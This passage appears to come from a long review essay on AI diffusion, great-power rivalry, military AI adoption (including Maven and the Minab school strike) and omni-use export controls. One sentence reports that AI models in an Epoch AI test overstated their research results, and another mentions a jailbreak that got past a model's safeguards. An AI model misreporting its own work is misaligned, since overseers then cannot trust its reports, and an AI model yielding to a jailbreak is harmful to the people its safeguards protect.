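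Ding points to attempts, including Petralia's, to use patents to measure how general a technology is, though researchers have yet to agree on a measure. He concedes that he has not specified which training arrangements work. They have changed from night lectures to computer science degrees, but their purpose has remained to widen and systematise engineering knowledge. That describes the history fairly but offers little guidance for education policy. The circularity would matter less if researchers measured the supply of engineers first and adoption afterwards. The book's statistical test comes closest to doing this.

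Drezner also calls the argument "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates losers as well as winners, and he sees nothing in the book about those trade-offs. Elected politicians also have little reason to act in time if a power shift begins decades before anyone can see it. Ding accepts part of this. A subsidy for one industry creates a small group of grateful firms, while the benefits of training more engineers are spread across the economy, among people who are unlikely to organise to defend it. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that decentralised science and technology systems may cope better because they can respond faster to changes in the demand for engineering skills. He cites the workforce programmes in the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as an example of a long-term investment, provided that the government carries them out in full. Beyond that, Ding thinks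 his job was to find the right answer and leaves policymakers to act on it.

The most important objection for rivalry between states is that Ding focuses mainly on conditions within each country. Wei and Solingen point out that a state may depend on foreign suppliers, standards and platforms to spread a technology at all. They ask why the United States let technology flow to China for several decades, and whether politics can raise "firewalls" against diffusion. Their example of a firewall is the attempt by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy, which may itself be a general-purpose technology. A great power can therefore fall behind because a rival cuts off its access to a technology or because its own politicians block the technology's spread.

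### Whether China has a diffusion deficit

Ding's best-known application of the theory is to China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a short statement of his case, separates a state's capacity to make new inventions from its capacity to spread them. Ding thinks observers overrate China when they infer from its patents, scientific papers and research budgets that it is catching up fast, because it is much weaker at getting ordinary firms to adopt what it invents or imports. His essay in the China Leadership Monitor applies this to AI and finds a significant "implementation gap", citing as evidence Chinese firms' limited use of earlier information technology, regulatory obstacles, and a shortage of skilled AI practitioners.

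Ding concluded from this, in the book and in an interview with The Wire China, that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, and that political leaders are worrying about the wrong things. American policy has concentrated on keeping the most advanced technology from China, mainly through export controls on chips. In his response to the reviewers, Ding calls it self-destructive to shut out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

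Kang reads some of the same evidence more favourably to China. He cites an estimate from Ding's own book that 78 per cent of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007 came from rising productivity. China evidently absorbed technology on an enormous scale, even if much of it was decades old elsewhere. Kang adds that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's income per head to match America's output. Ding answers that China's economy is still only about 65 per cent the size of America's, and that the gap in efficiency is wider. His figure uses market exchange rates. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, though it remains far behind per person.

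China's government has since made diffusion an explicit goal. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan sets a target of more than 70 per cent "penetration" for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These are targets for use, so Beijing appears to have reached much the same conclusion as Ding. But like the American surveys of AI use, they give little indication of how deeply AI is used.

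Seow warned about this kind of measurement in the roundtable, asking what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics. Comparisons of China and the United States illustrate his point. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) has the advantage of measuring work done. It used a program that recognises AI-written code to analyse contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share their projects, and compared countries by the developers' locations. In the United States the share of code written by AI rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30 per cent by the end of 2024. In Germany, France, India, Russia and China it was between 12 and 24 per cent. China was at least 6 percentage points behind, although the American lead was shrinking.

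That supports Ding, but only for one occupation and only up to 2024. OpenAI does not offer its products in China, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, so Chinese programmers have had much better tools since the data ended. Many of them also keep their code on Chinese sites, which *Who is using AI to code?* does not cover.

Surveys of the general public show a smaller difference, if any. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. In a survey from early that year, the Pew Research Center found that 34 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The American figure is too low for a strict comparison because it leaves out people who used only other products, but China was not far behind in the share of people who had tried the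 technology. If the deficit Ding describes persists, it is more likely to be in how firms use AI than in how many people have access to it, and the evidence on firms is too limited to say which country is ahead in 2026.

In *Beyond the Frontier*, Curtis (2026) accepts Ding's theory but draws the opposite conclusion about who is winning. He thinks China is pulling ahead in "infrastructures of diffusion", meaning the power stations, networks, ports and data links that carry a technology through a society and across borders. He credits China's five-year plans and its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of construction abroad that began in 2013 and involves more than two thirds of the world's countries. The United States once built highways, dams and rural power lines on this scale, but Curtis thinks short political and financial cycles now prevent this. He proposes a public investment institution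 that could start with about a trillion dollars.

Curtis is right that AI needs electricity and data centres as well as engineers, and that a great power may gain from spreading its technology to allies. But he gives no figures for adoption, and China's ability to build infrastructure, such as a railway in Kenya, is little evidence of how well a factory in Hunan uses AI. Ding doubted whether Chinese firms would make good use of what the country has, and Curtis does not address the shortage of skills that Ding thinks matters most. As Gul observed, most of the Chinese AI industry focuses more on applications than on having the best model, which is a more direct reason to think the deficit may be closing.

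### Whether AI will keep to the old timetable

Ding expects the contest over AI to last many decades, because earlier general-purpose technologies took that long to spread. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, gives the fullest argument for a similar pace. It distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the building of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Methods may improve very quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people learn new habits, firms reorganise and regulators become satisfied. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

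Many people have tried generative AI, but it assists with only a small share of work. *Who on earth is using GenAI* (Liu and Wang, 2025) found that generative AI had reached almost every economy within 16 months of ChatGPT's release, far faster than electricity or the computer. But ChatGPT, which received more than 80 per cent of the traffic to such tools, had less than 2 per cent of Google's reach. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The number of users can grow very fast when a product needs only a web browser, but its effect on productivity depends on how many hours of work it assists.

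AI has improved a great deal since they wrote. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates a limit of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new and harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these are software tasks, and the longest times come from tasks whose answers a tester can check, unlike much office work. METR also saw progress on tasks that are hard to score.

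Fast progress in models does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected methods to run ahead of adoption, as they have so far in American firms. AI would undermine their argument if it sped up its own improvement so much that it could also do the slow work of adoption, and the leading laboratories disagree about how near that is. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of its code changes. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's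 leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies were partly measuring different things. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate how much of the work its model leads, while Google DeepMind looked at whether its AI systems were improving faster. Both could be right, because a laboratory can hand over much of its work to AI and still have to wait for experiments, chips or good ideas. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean the company is progressing 45 times as fast.

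Outside tests also suggest that coming up with ideas is still the hard part of automating AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), found that agents could do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. AI had by then solved famous problems in mathematics, so a general lack of ingenuity does not explain these failures. Unlike a proof, which can be checked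 as soon as it is written, a training method has to be tested in slow and costly experiments.

The speed of progress also changes how much a lead in models is worth. Suppose the benefit a country gets from AI is the quality of its models multiplied by how widely it uses them. If quality doubles every D months, a country L months behind must use AI 2^(L/D) times as widely as the leader to get the same benefit. When quality doubles once a year, a country three months behind needs about 1.2 times the leader's use, and one nine months behind needs 1.7 times. When it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's rate for the length of tasks models can finish, they need 1.8 times and 5.7 times. That rate exaggerates the effect, because a model that can finish tasks twice as long is not worth twice as much to most firms. Still, the faster models improve, the harder it is for a country to make up for a lag by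 using them more, and the more leading-sector theory applies.

AI could also weaken the central mechanism in Ding's theory. Countries needed engineers to install steam engines and computers, but Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different, because it replaces workers and may drive its own diffusion. If agents learn to redesign a hospital's records or a factory's schedules, a country short of engineers could rent agents or use open-weight models. China would benefit especially, since Ding gives a shortage of skilled people as one of the main causes of its diffusion deficit. So far, agents have taken over this kind of work mainly in software, where the firms adopting AI already employed many programmers.

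## How general-purpose technologies change military power

A general-purpose technology can strengthen armed forces directly, through new equipment, and indirectly, by making the factories that supply them more productive. Ding and Dafoe argue that the advantage goes to armed forces backed by strong civilian industry. Other political scientists have suggested that private firms may spread such technologies so fast that weaker armed forces catch up. A great power can hold back for a few years without much danger if catching up is easy, but waiting is risky if catching up is hard, which strengthens the case that states have to compete.

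### The theory of general-purpose military transformations

Ding and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the way a technology such as electricity changes armed forces. They think of a military as a small economy in which each branch has to find its own uses for the technology, so the effects are broad. Computers, for example, helped with targeting, supply, codebreaking and many other tasks. Nuclear weapons changed strategy, but nuclear fission had few other military applications.

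General-purpose technologies strengthen militaries partly through industry, because more productive factories can make more and better weapons. Ding and Dafoe cite Michael Beckley's analysis of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively. The military effects also take decades to arrive, for much the same reasons as the effects in factories.

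The article's main claim, which an earlier version calls the industrial dependency hypothesis, is that a general-purpose technology gives the greatest advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Civilians have many more uses for electricity or computers than soldiers do, so most of the engineers, money and improvements are outside the military. A government needs civilian electricians and manufacturers to electrify its army, whereas it can maintain nuclear weapons without a large nuclear power industry.

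A weak industry also undermines more military uses of a technology than resistance inside the military does. Suppose an armed force could use a technology in 20 ways, each worth one unit of strength. If admirals who dislike the technology block two of those uses, the force loses 2 units. If a shortage of engineers makes half of the uses fail, it loses 10.

### How armed forces adopted electricity

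Electricity changed war mainly through lighting, power and communications. In the Franco-Prussian War, French searchlights picked out the Prussian troops besieging Paris. On warships, electrical instruments helped crews calculate the range, and one officer could fire all the guns together. This central control of heavy guns was the main advance in the dreadnought, the new battleship of the early twentieth century. Radio helped admirals coordinate their fleets, and British listeners used German radio signals to track U-boats. Early observers had expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon, but nobody built one. Magazines predicted electric rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful enough electrical weapon would bring world peace.

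Even experts misjudged the military uses of general-purpose technologies. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who led American efforts to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the war with Japan that began that year, Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships.

To measure the delay, Ding and Dafoe followed two electrical inventions through different branches:

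| Use | First introduced | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain, with gaps) |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | First World War | 1914 (half the British battlefleet) |
| Electrically powered army machine guns | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s (United States) |

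Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and Germany took another 50 years to equip its whole air force with radio. The last row is less convincing because it uses a machine gun from the Vietnam War to date armies' adoption of electricity, although the American government had already bought 1,300 telephones for military use in 1905.

Part of the delay came from a shortage of skills. According to Ding and Dafoe, civilian employers were paying electricians about $100 a month shortly before the First World War, while the US Army paid equally skilled sergeants about $40. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, but the cost of running a separate system eventually led it to adopt the civilian standard. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers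 saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. American industry did not hold the navy back, so an organisational explanation fits this part of the case better than an industrial one.

The indirect effect through factories is harder to establish. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war broke out in 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Cheap electricity helped, but so did vast wartime spending, and Britain started from almost nothing. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge a five-country study that found no general boost to productivity from electric power. They prefer later work by Petralia, which measures adoption by patents instead of electricity consumption and finds a boost. But patents record invention, and Ding's account of economic leadership holds that use matters more than invention.

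### Britain, Russia and the submarine

The test of the industrial dependency hypothesis compares Britain and Russia around the First World War. Russia was a great power, and observers thought its strength was growing rapidly, but its electrical industry was far behind. Its output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Britain had an effective wireless communication system and could recruit some of the best civilian engineers to intercept enemy signals, while Russia had one of the worst communication systems of any major army.

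Poor communications contributed to Russia's defeat at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914. One of its two main armies there had only 25 telephones and a few Morse code machines. Russian troops also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders and went on to capture about 100,000 men. A former American signals officer and a military historian, quoted by Ding and Dafoe, concluded that the defeat "was largely due to an almost total lack of signal communication".

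The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms, with some success. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own. When the First World War cut off imports, its factories could not make the transformers and measuring instruments that foreign suppliers had provided.

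Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its armed forces may have been worse at adopting anything new. Submarines help test these explanations because they were as disruptive as electricity and arrived in the same period, but had few uses. If poverty or conservatism explained Russia's failure, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines, but it was not. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric boats, some as good as any abroad, and had launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, its Bars-class submarines sank 8 merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there in all.

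The comparison makes it less likely that general backwardness explains the whole gap, but it does not isolate the effect of a general-purpose technology. Scale may explain part of the difference. A navy can crew 18 submarines from a small group of specialists, while an army of millions needs huge quantities of equipment. Russia also ran short of rifles and shells early in the war, and neither is a general-purpose technology. The two technologies are also not fully separate, since Russian submarines depended on German diesel-electric engines.

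Ding and Dafoe recognise the limits of a single case. Their study of electricity shows that a great power can spend heavily on a general-purpose technology and still fail to use it widely for a decade or more, but it cannot establish how much electricity affected the outcome of any battle or whether AI will follow the same course.

### Adoption capacity and the case for rapid diffusion

Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. He calls it an "enabler" because it can improve many other technologies. In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force must change to use it. The cost is lower when the technology has a commercial market, and higher when it requires expensive hardware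 that only armed forces buy. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main task, or lowers the status of an elite group such as fighter pilots.

The history of the aircraft carrier shows how organisation affects what a military gains from a technology. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and mostly wanted aircraft to spot targets for the big guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Similarly, in the nineteenth century, European armies all had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them well.

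Horowitz argues that military AI could spread quickly and narrow the gap between the United States, China and other countries if commercial firms keep driving its development and soldiers need much the same algorithms as civilians. Trained algorithms are easy to copy and take far less computing power to run than to create. But if the most important military uses come from secret research, or if the computing costs too much for most countries, he expects the leaders to keep their advantage. A country that failed to adapt would then lose more than it would if AI spread quickly.

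Drezner, a political scientist who reviewed Ding's book, claims more generally that "general purpose tech has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech". By prestige technology he means projects such as space programmes, which need more public money and have higher fixed costs. Ding and Dafoe therefore disagree with Drezner, but with only one of the futures Horowitz considers.

Horowitz also points out that Kenneth Waltz at first expected states to copy each other's military technology quickly, but later research found the process much more complicated. Anarchy can give a state a strong motive to copy a rival, but the state may still lack the engineers to do so or have admirals who resist change.

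### Evidence that would separate the views

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as adoption. Ding and Dafoe would not say that an army has adopted electricity just because it has bought a dynamo. By that standard, chatbots in many defence ministries are weak evidence that those countries' armed forces have adopted AI. A fair test would follow many uses of AI, from supply to intelligence, in several armed forces over a number of years.

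If Drezner is right, countries with weak AI industries should soon be using AI in most branches of their armed forces. If the industrial dependency hypothesis is right, these countries should have only isolated successes, like Russia's electric mines. If organisation matters most, countries with equally strong AI industries should differ widely in how well their armed forces use AI. China's strong AI industry would make it a useful case, but it has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders know little about how well its forces would use AI in one.

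Ukraine's experience offers some evidence that general-purpose technologies spread quickly. In *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?*, by Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek, Erica Lonergan describes how Ukraine has used AI in drones and intelligence analysis, even though it has none of the world's leading AI companies. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, likewise says the war proved the value of cheap drones and commercial technology. These systems rely partly on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, so Ukraine has access to a capability it does not control.

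### Maven in the war on Iran

The American campaign against Iran is the largest recent test of AI in war. In 2018 Maven was a project to analyse drone video. Horowitz expected armed forces to adopt it easily, because it saved analysts work without threatening pilots' status or changing how the services operated. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself but that the US military declined to fund. By 2026 Maven had become the system that combined intelligence and suggested strikes. This fits both his theory and Ding and Dafoe's prediction that AI would matter more in intelligence and decision support than in robotic weapons.

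The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, but that pace is weaker evidence of what AI contributed, because planners had presumably chosen many of those targets before the war. The United States also has more money, more combat experience and a far stronger AI industry than Iran, so its success in striking targets cannot show which of these advantages mattered most.

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that, on electricity's timetable, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Language models were used in the Iran war a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. This should be compared with the first use of radio in war, in 1904, rather than with the 15 years the US Navy took to integrate radio. Britain's navy still had gaps in its radio network ten years after that first use, so early use of AI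 in war is compatible with a long delay before its full effects. According to Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered every service to adopt Maven by September 2026. If the services have done so and use it for more than targeting, AI is spreading faster than electricity did, but the order alone doesn't prove that they have. The forecast is also hard to refute in 2026 because it covers four decades.

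### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, put the dead at more than 150, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, but the Pentagon had still not released its full review when Bloomberg described it in September.

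The error began with outdated American intelligence, which still listed the site as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Officers are supposed to check older records against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of the process.

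Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. Bloomberg's account of the unreleased Pentagon review lists excessive trust in AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and satellite images. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Such mistakes can also happen without AI. By the American account, outdated maps led to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

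AI can still make such a mistake more likely to get through, because it speeds up choosing targets more than checking them. If a team needs an hour to check a target properly, checking 1,000 in a day takes about 42 teams working around the clock. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, which left fewer people to catch errors.

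Some targeting experts want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. Such software might well have caught the error at Minab, but it would need accurate databases and enough people to review the warnings, so organisational change would still be needed.

### Dependence on commercial AI firms

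Private money now pays for much of the technology that armed forces want. Bego cites estimates that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. All private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion that year. These sums reflect what investors expect governments to buy, not what armed forces have learned to use. Large American technology companies spent far more, at least $300 billion, on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Similarly, Fiske wrote in 1896 that investment in electrical research and companies was many times greater than investment in all the navy's ships.

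A strong industry helps a military only if the two can agree on what firms will supply and on what terms. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required military AI contracts to permit "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. On 27 February the government declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it normally applies to firms with links to foreign adversaries, and raised the possibility of using an emergency wartime production law against it. Anthropic sued. Stephen Weymouth argues that such confrontations will continue, because a few private companies control tools that the military needs and no institution has settled who decides how to use them.

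The US Army changed its equipment to suit the electricity industry when it depended on civilian power, but the Pentagon has tried to make an AI company change its terms. It can do this partly because America has several leading AI companies, including xAI, whose Grok model also worked within Maven. The size of the American industry makes the government less dependent on any one firm, though it also makes the military more dependent on the industry as a whole.

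Most other countries have fewer options. Bego thinks high defence spending could help smaller powers build their own AI industries, though she calls her projections speculative. Sarah Godek expects the United States and China to pull further ahead, because they dominate the chips, data centres and cloud services AI runs on. Any country can download a strong Chinese open-weight model, but a military that wants to use one on secret intelligence needs its own secure data centres, with advanced chips and plenty of electricity. Countries that cannot afford these would have to send their secrets to American or Chinese computers, and a quarrel with the host government could cut off their access.

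## What "omni-use" adds to "dual-use"

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models. The company had no quick way to tell who was foreign, so Americans lost access as well. Officials were worried about hacking, one of the models' thousands of uses. Export controls on dual-use goods assume that officials can pick out the goods or the buyers that matter. Some writers on AI prefer "omni-use" because they doubt that this assumption still holds, but many of them mean little more than "useful for many things".

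### Where the two terms came from

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited their sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It kept separate lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar's 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods. Each member enforces the lists through its own laws.

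The dual-use list covers items that meet stated technical specifications. CoCom, for example, restricted milling machines that could cut along several axes at once, because they could shape submarine propellers, but it did not restrict simpler machines. This method works when a measurable feature separates the sensitive version of a product from the ordinary one.

"Dual-use" has a second meaning. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) explains that American export rules contrast civilian with military uses, while biologists contrast benefit with harm. A study of how a virus spreads can be dual-use in the biologists' sense even if no military is interested in it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no standard definition for AI and borrowed one from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked. The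 order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by the serious risks it could pose, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or automating the search for software flaws to attack, which are risks whether or not the user is a soldier.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, was dissatisfied with the existing controls well before that. In April 2018 he told Congress that the AI that diagnoses tumours from X-rays can also help train systems to watch or target people (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). Traditional controls did not seem to him to apply to software that spreads widely and runs on standard computers. He still called AI "dual use" in that testimony, but around the middle of the year he called it "an omni-use technology" in his newsletter (*Import AI #99*). His example was a program trained on fraudulent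 web addresses that had worked in the past. It raised the success rate of such addresses against automated detectors from 0.69 per cent to 20.9 per cent, using the same basic components that others use to build the detectors.

Five years later, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave the word a larger role in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which describes AI and synthetic biology as "inherently general and therefore omni-use". In the summary by NDU Press (2025), this is one of four features that make a technology hard to contain, along with very rapid improvement, increasing autonomy, and asymmetric effects, which allow a small group to do great damage. Suleyman did not use the word consistently. A few weeks before the book came out, he co-wrote *The AI power paradox* (2023), which makes much the same point about AI but uses the label "dual use", and notes that the systems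 that drive cars can also drive tanks.

### European proposals

Two European security writers took up the term in October 2025. Chris Kremidas-Courtney, in EPC's *From Dual-Use to Omni-Use* (2025), argues that dividing technologies into civilian and military may have suited jet engines and radar but is now out of date. Ukrainians use consumer 3D printers to make drone parts near the front, and the same kind of machine made ventilator valves during the Covid-19 pandemic. Kalushi (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, makes a similar case. Both rely on a study from Germany's Bundeswehr University, which drew on interviews with investors, regulators and military officials and found that new technologies often move between civilian and military work with little adaptation, and that rigid classification slows them down.

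Kremidas-Courtney proposes changes to two kinds of EU law. The first is export law, where he wants the EU to rewrite the Dual-Use Regulation to recognise omni-use technologies. He does not say what an exporter would then have to do differently. Kalushi reports that dual-use goods made up only about 2 per cent of the EU's exports to the rest of the world in early 2025, and warns that catch-all controls on every destination would burden industry. Recognising omni-use would change nothing unless the EU also required licences for at least some of these technologies, but requiring them for everything with many uses, including most software, would mean examining far more trade.

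Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, funds only civilian projects, while the European Defence Fund funds military ones. Kremidas-Courtney wants both to require "omni-use by design", so that applicants plan from the start for civilian, defence and emergency uses. Kalushi suggests concentrating on the middle stage of development, when engineers are testing prototypes and can still adapt them for both civilian and military markets without an expensive redesign. Suleyman sees omni-use as a reason to contain a technology, whereas these writers see it as a reason to fund one and to bring armies and civilian firms closer together. If they succeed, rivals will find it even harder to tell whether European research is meant for civilian or military use.

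### Three properties in one word

The word "omni-use" runs together three properties that cause different problems for anyone who wants to control a technology:

- **Many uses.** A ban on the technology is costly because it also stops the harmless uses.
- **Cheap switching.** The owner can move from one use to another with little time, money or skill, so a promise about today's use says little about next month's.
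- **No outward sign.** An outsider cannot tell which use the owner intends, so even an honest promise is hard to verify.

A technology can have some of these properties without the others, as the following comparison shows.

| Technology | Many uses | Cheap switching | No outward sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, if the user already has the machines | Partly: current looks the same everywhere, but the machines are often visible |
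| Enriched uranium | No: mainly reactor fuel, ship propulsion, research and bombs | Partly: reactor fuel needs further enrichment to make a bomb | No: inspectors can measure how enriched it is |
| 3D printers | Yes | Yes: a new design file and sometimes a new material | Partly: the printer gives no sign, but its products do |
| AI chips | Yes | Yes: a different program | Yes: a data centre is visible, but the work it does is not |
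| Frontier model | Yes | Yes: a different request | Yes for a rival state, less so for a company that can read the requests |

Uranium is easier to control than AI mainly because inspectors can check for its military use. Switching it to that use is easier than people often suppose, since more than half the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is already done by the time it is suitable for an ordinary power station. But the remaining work takes equipment that inspectors can look for and produces material they can test. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, a post on the International Center for Law & Economics blog Truth on the Market, compares AI to malware instead, because both are hard to contain and easy to adapt.

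The three properties matter when at least one use of a technology is dangerous and the technology itself provides much of what that use requires. They do not make a technology dangerous on their own. Electricity comes close to having all three, but a person who wants to do serious harm with it also needs a machine designed for the purpose. A frontier model can also supply some of the design.

How visible a use is also depends on who is looking. A Chinese official studying satellite images of an American data centre can estimate its size but can't tell what its chips are computing. Anthropic can read what customers ask its models but may not be able to tell what they want the answers for. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the user sees the requests. Rival governments can usually see the least, which worsens the security dilemma and makes arms control harder.

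### Whether omni-use is only a new name for general-purpose

A sceptic could say that "omni-use" is just a new name for what economists call general-purpose technology. Suleyman himself derives one from the other in his phrase "inherently general and therefore omni-use". His book counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and treats the coming wave as the 25th, as Captain Brad Worley notes in his review for Air University Press. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) calls AI omni-use because it can serve "an exceedingly broad range of sectors and domains", and quotes Horowitz's description of AI as an "enabler" in support. If omni-use means only this breadth of use, "general-purpose" is the better term, because economists have spent three decades testing and criticising it.

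But Suleyman's "therefore" does not hold for every general-purpose technology. Steam power had many uses, but a cotton mill's engine could not power a warship until someone built the warship, so switching to military use was difficult and easy for rivals to observe. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* mentions ease of switching almost in passing, when it adds that AI systems can move between sectors "perhaps with small amounts of tuning".

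A technology can also be dual-use without being general-purpose. A simple program that scans software for flaws has only one function, so economists would not call it general-purpose. But the same program serves repair and intrusion equally well, and nothing in it shows which the user intends. A frontier model can also scan for flaws, but a government that restricts this use may also restrict thousands of others.

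The objection is therefore correct about the way many writers use "omni-use". The term adds concerns about control and threat to the economists' concern with growth, but only when it refers to how easily a technology can be switched between uses and how its purpose can be hidden, as well as to the number of uses.

### How export law treats AI models

Export lists cover AI models, if at all, as "software" or as "technology". Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains when each needs a licence. Unlisted software still needs one if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology, which the Wassenaar definition limits to the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, needs one only if it is "required" for the features that put the product on the list.

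A model trained only to guide a missile would probably meet these tests, but a general model that can help with missile guidance among thousands of other tasks probably would not, because nobody designed it for that purpose. Governments can also use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items headed for particular dangerous uses, such as nuclear weapons, but these require officials to know something about the buyer's plans. Software that anyone can freely obtain, including many open-weight models, is generally exempt. Brockmann says that controls cannot cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

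Before June 2026, US export controls on AI applied mainly to chips. A Biden-era rule would have covered the weights of some models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two products, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos with fewer, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, showed officials a report that Thursday night on a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

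The order arrived the next day at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either product, wherever they were. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching both off for everyone.

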